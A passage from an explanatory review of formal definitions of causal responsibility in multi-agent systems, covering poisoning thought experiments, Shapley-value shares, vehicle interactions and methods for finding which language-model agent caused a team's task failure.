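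They propose two requirements for a definition and support each with a poisoning story. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will do so unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and not at the second. The victim would have lived only if the assassin had held back both times, so the smallest but-for cause oddly includes both his poisoning the water the first time and his not poisoning it the second time. The requirement of *counterfactual eligibility* rules this out by allowing an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the counterfactual world used for the test.

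In the second story, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, if the poison stays in the wine, an antidote in the wine saves the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Under the second requirement, *actual cause-witness minimality*, a cause and the actions held fixed with it must not contain a smaller combination that is enough to change the outcome. Changing the assassin's choice alone would save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

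Their own definition meets both requirements. It starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have altered the outcome. The cause consists of the actions in this set whose agents would still have been in the same information state with those changes made. The remaining actions in the set are only circumstances.

This definition matches the majority verdicts on the trainee assassin and the railway engineer. The victim lives only if neither the trainee nor the supervisor shoots, but the supervisor would have seen the trainee lose his nerve, so only the trainee's shot is a cause. The engineer's flip is not a cause, because the train arrives whatever she does and no other agent is involved.

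But the definition gives the wrong result for the deleted database. It considers only what agents do, so we can't hold fixed that the second command deleted nothing. The smallest set contains both commands, and neither agent knew about the other, so the two commands count as a joint cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses the same definition and compares Suzy to a car's autopilot, Billy to the human overseeing it and the bottle to an injured pedestrian. Taken literally, the comparison would make an overseer part of the cause even if the overseer's mistake came too late to matter.

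To find out how often other definitions break the two requirements, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents played as a team against two opponents, and the researchers looked for causes of the team's failures to win. They examined 50 games for each of five deck sizes. With six cards per player, the two agents made 12 moves between them. In most of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more moves that broke the first requirement and produced at least four causes that broke the second. The but-for test always met the second requirement but broke the first even more often.

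The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting these violations in any one game was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated the degrees. With Chockler and Halpern's measure, enforcing the second requirement changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games. The experiment assumes both requirements, so it shows how much they affect the degrees but not whether they are right.

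Chockler and Halpern's measure has another weakness if agents can try again. An assassin who would have poisoned the water at the second chance has degree 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. An assassin who would have tried only once has degree 1. A more determined killer is therefore less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by not counting the agent's own backup actions. If a cause contains m of the agent's actions, and the cause and its circumstances contain n actions in total, of which w are the agent's own backups, they replace

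m/n with m/(n − w).

Both assassins then have degree 1. This correction matters for software, since many programs automatically retry a command that fails.

These calculations assume that we know each agent's policy and every chance event in the run. The 2023 paper uses a search method to approximate the degrees with limited computing power. It also reports that when the chance events are uncertain, a good approximation may be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

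### Trapping a third vehicle

Vehicles and robots can affect each other without touching, by taking away room to move. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this effect. One agent's responsibility for another's path is

(V′ − V)/(V′ + ε),

limited to values between −1 and 1. V is the size of the other agent's set of safe moves, meaning those that avoid a collision. V′ is what the size would have been if the first agent had made the move that people would normally expect. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path scores 0.3 because it removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's safe moves. The pedestrian, who slows down to make room, scores −0.1.

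In another of their examples, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third that is standing still. The third agent has no safe move left, and it would also have had none if only one of them had accelerated, so V and V′ are both 0 and each accelerating agent scores 0. George and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using group responsibility in such cases. We can apply their formula to the pair by replacing both moves at once. The third agent would then have had some safe moves, so the pair's score is almost exactly 1, but we still have to decide how to divide it between the two agents.

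Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, avoid the gap by looking at coalitions. They distinguish three kinds of causal responsibility:

- *Active*: the agent's actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
- *Passive*: the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.
- *Contributive*: the agent belonged to a coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the coalition's actions did not.

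Passive responsibility corresponds to the but-for test, and contributive responsibility corresponds to a version of NESS. If three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, nobody is actively or passively responsible, but all three have contributive responsibility. The same is true of the three votes for a proposal that needed two.

Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent has contributive responsibility for any outcome that was not inevitable. The actions of all the agents together guarantee what happened. If the outcome was not inevitable, the empty coalition does not guarantee it, so removing agents from the full coalition one at a time must break the guarantee at some point. The agent whose removal breaks it has contributive responsibility.

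The drawback is that an agent can be responsible even if it acted too late to have any effect. Each deletion command was enough to destroy the database whatever the other agent did, so both agents have active and contributive responsibility for the loss. This notion assigns responsibility in the case of the trapped vehicle, but it can't distinguish the command that deleted the data from the one that ran after the data was gone.

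Contributive responsibility is also all or nothing. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from a similar NESS condition but divides responsibility using the *Shapley value*. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the probability of the outcome when it joins a coalition, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. The calculation assumes that agents outside the coalition do whatever makes the outcome least likely.

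For the deletion commands, whichever agent joins first raises the probability of loss from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. For the two checkers, taking the fault as given, the first to join adds nothing because the other would still catch the fault, and the second raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2. The Shapley value gives the same shares to two agents who were each enough to cause the harm and to two who could each have prevented it.

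### Decisive errors in teams of language models

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and when. This can be hard to find out. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a made-up fact or a wrong tool call can spread through later exchanges and hide the original error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this question into a standard research problem. They define a *decisive error* as follows:

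1. Take a failed run and a mistaken step in it.
2. Replace that step with a correct one and leave the earlier steps unchanged.
3. Adjust the later steps accordingly.
4. If the run now succeeds, the mistake is a decisive error.

An error is decisive if correcting that step would have made the run succeed, and if there are several such errors, the earliest is selected. This is a but-for test, so it can fail when causes are redundant. Suppose a team of agents has to calculate the price of a train journey in euros. One agent copies the wrong fare, and later another independently uses the wrong exchange rate. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the answer wrong because of the other, so neither is decisive.

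The third step is complicated because Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later step becomes correct, correcting the fare also corrects the exchange rate, and the fare becomes the decisive error. But then any earlier slip would also count as decisive, even a harmless spelling mistake, because correcting it would make the rest of the run correct. For the test to separate serious mistakes from harmless ones, later steps must change only in response to the correction. On that reading, no error is decisive in this case.

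Some later researchers keep the definition and try to apply it better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present CHIEF, which turns a log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, and ignores mistakes that the agents later correct. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, also look for the earliest single correction that would reverse the failure. They warn that replaying runs can give unstable answers because changing one step often alters later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents.

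Three other responses from 2026 change the rule itself. When no single correction would make the run succeed, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if answers can be partly right. If a run can only succeed or fail, correcting only the fare or only the exchange rate doesn't reduce the failure, so the two mistakes tie.

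*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent from a given step instead of imagining a correct step. The same model chooses again at that step and continues the run, and this is repeated many times to see how often the run fails. Rerunning an early step also reruns every later step, so early steps can look important even when they are not. Shah therefore picks the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

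Shah uses Shapley values for mistakes that interact. A coalition is a set of steps that keep their actual results while the model resamples the others. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those steps received Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. The expected total was 0.91, which implies that each relevant step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when resampled.

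Shah did not test a case with two mistakes that are each enough to cause failure, but the result is easy to calculate. With the same 30 per cent error rate, a fresh run fails with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Keeping either mistake raises this to 1, and keeping the other as well adds nothing. The two mistakes share the increase of 0.49 equally, so each gets 0.245. The method therefore identifies both mistakes, although neither passes the but-for test.

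Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, take the agents' jobs into account. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact that a later agent is supposed to check, the run can still recover until the checker misses the mistake, so they attribute the failure to the checker.

The next table applies these rules to the wrong fare and exchange rate, and to the faulty update whose two checkers work one after the other.

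| Rule | Two mistakes, each enough | A fault that two checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Nobody | The agent that wrote the fault |
| Largest reduction in failure | A tie at zero, if answers are only right or wrong | The agent that wrote the fault |
| Point of commitment | The first mistake | The second checker |
| Shapley values over reruns | Both mistakes | The writer and both checkers |
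| Last missed chance | The first mistake | The second checker |

Only the Shapley values include everyone who went wrong in both cases. The point of commitment and the last missed chance leave out the second of the two sufficient mistakes, because the run had already failed. They also leave out the first checker, even though both checkers made the same error.

Benchmarks can't show which rule is best, because each benchmark has a rule built in. Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts named a single responsible agent and step for each failure. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, and they were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, with 220 failures and full records of what each agent saw.

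| Work | Date | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2025 | Who&When, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CHIEF | February 2026 | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 77.59% | 29.31% |
| CHIEF | February 2026 | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 76.80% | 52.00% |
| Chen and colleagues | April 2026 | TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
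| Chen and colleagues | April 2026 | TraceElephant, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In September 2026, *DCFA* reported raising step accuracy on Who&When by as much as 8.27 per cent over earlier methods. All these figures measure agreement with annotators who could name only one culprit, so a method that correctly reported two sufficient mistakes would score no higher for doing so. Poor records also limit accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

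### Matching the definition to the purpose

For *repair*, the but-for test is the right starting point if we apply it to groups of actions as well as single ones, because an engineer wants to know which changes would have prevented the failure. Definitions that hold other facts fixed can mislead her. Under them, the first deletion command is the cause, but if she blocks only that command, the second deletes the database. The smallest group that passes the but-for test contains both commands, so she has to block both. With the two checkers, improving either one would have been enough.

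There may be many such groups. In one card game that ended in a draw, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of a cause and its circumstances, each corresponding to a minimal set of changes that would have won the game. The engineer can choose the easiest repair, or look for an agent that keeps appearing across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were better at identifying such an agent than at explaining individual runs. In one system, all three methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error.

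*Blame* depends more on what each agent actually did. Production correctly separates the agent that deleted the database from the one that was too late, but Hall's version does not cover the checkers, because missing a fault is an omission. CNESS handles both cases, as long as the model is not so detailed that the problem of the unfired shot returns. CNESS covers only the causal part of blame, which also depends on what each agent believed and could have done. The agent that was too late may deserve criticism for trying to delete the database, but that is different from blaming it for the loss.

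*Compensation* has to cover the whole loss, even if several agents were each enough to cause it. NESS, like section 27 of the *Restatement*, suits this better than the but-for test, because it counts both companies as causes if their agents delete the database at exactly the same moment. Shapley values can then divide the loss between them, because the shares add up to the whole. Chockler and Halpern's degrees can't be used as shares, since the two checkers' degrees add up to 2. If one command arrived late, the company behind it has a good reason not to pay, but it needs a log showing the order of the commands.

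For *deterrence*, the order of arrival should matter much less. Both agents took the same unjustified risk, and a few milliseconds of network delay decided which one did the damage. Penalising only the first would leave the second just as dangerous. A better measure is the risk that each agent could have avoided. *CARGO* (2026) applies this measure to cooperative driving. It defines an agent's responsibility as the extra risk its action created compared with a safer alternative, and uses this during training to adjust the agents' behaviour.

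As with the marksmen who were certain of each other, the first agent adds no risk by sending its command if the second agent's command is certain. Parker and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents plan without assuming that they know what the others will do. Each agent checks whether any combination of the others' plans would make it responsible for the harm. At the planning stage, passive and contributive responsibility give the same answer. Each deleting agent must allow for the other sending nothing, in which case its own command would pass the but-for test.

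Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for the harm, the harm does not happen unless it was inevitable. Such a plan is not always available, but here each agent can simply not send the command, and the database survives.
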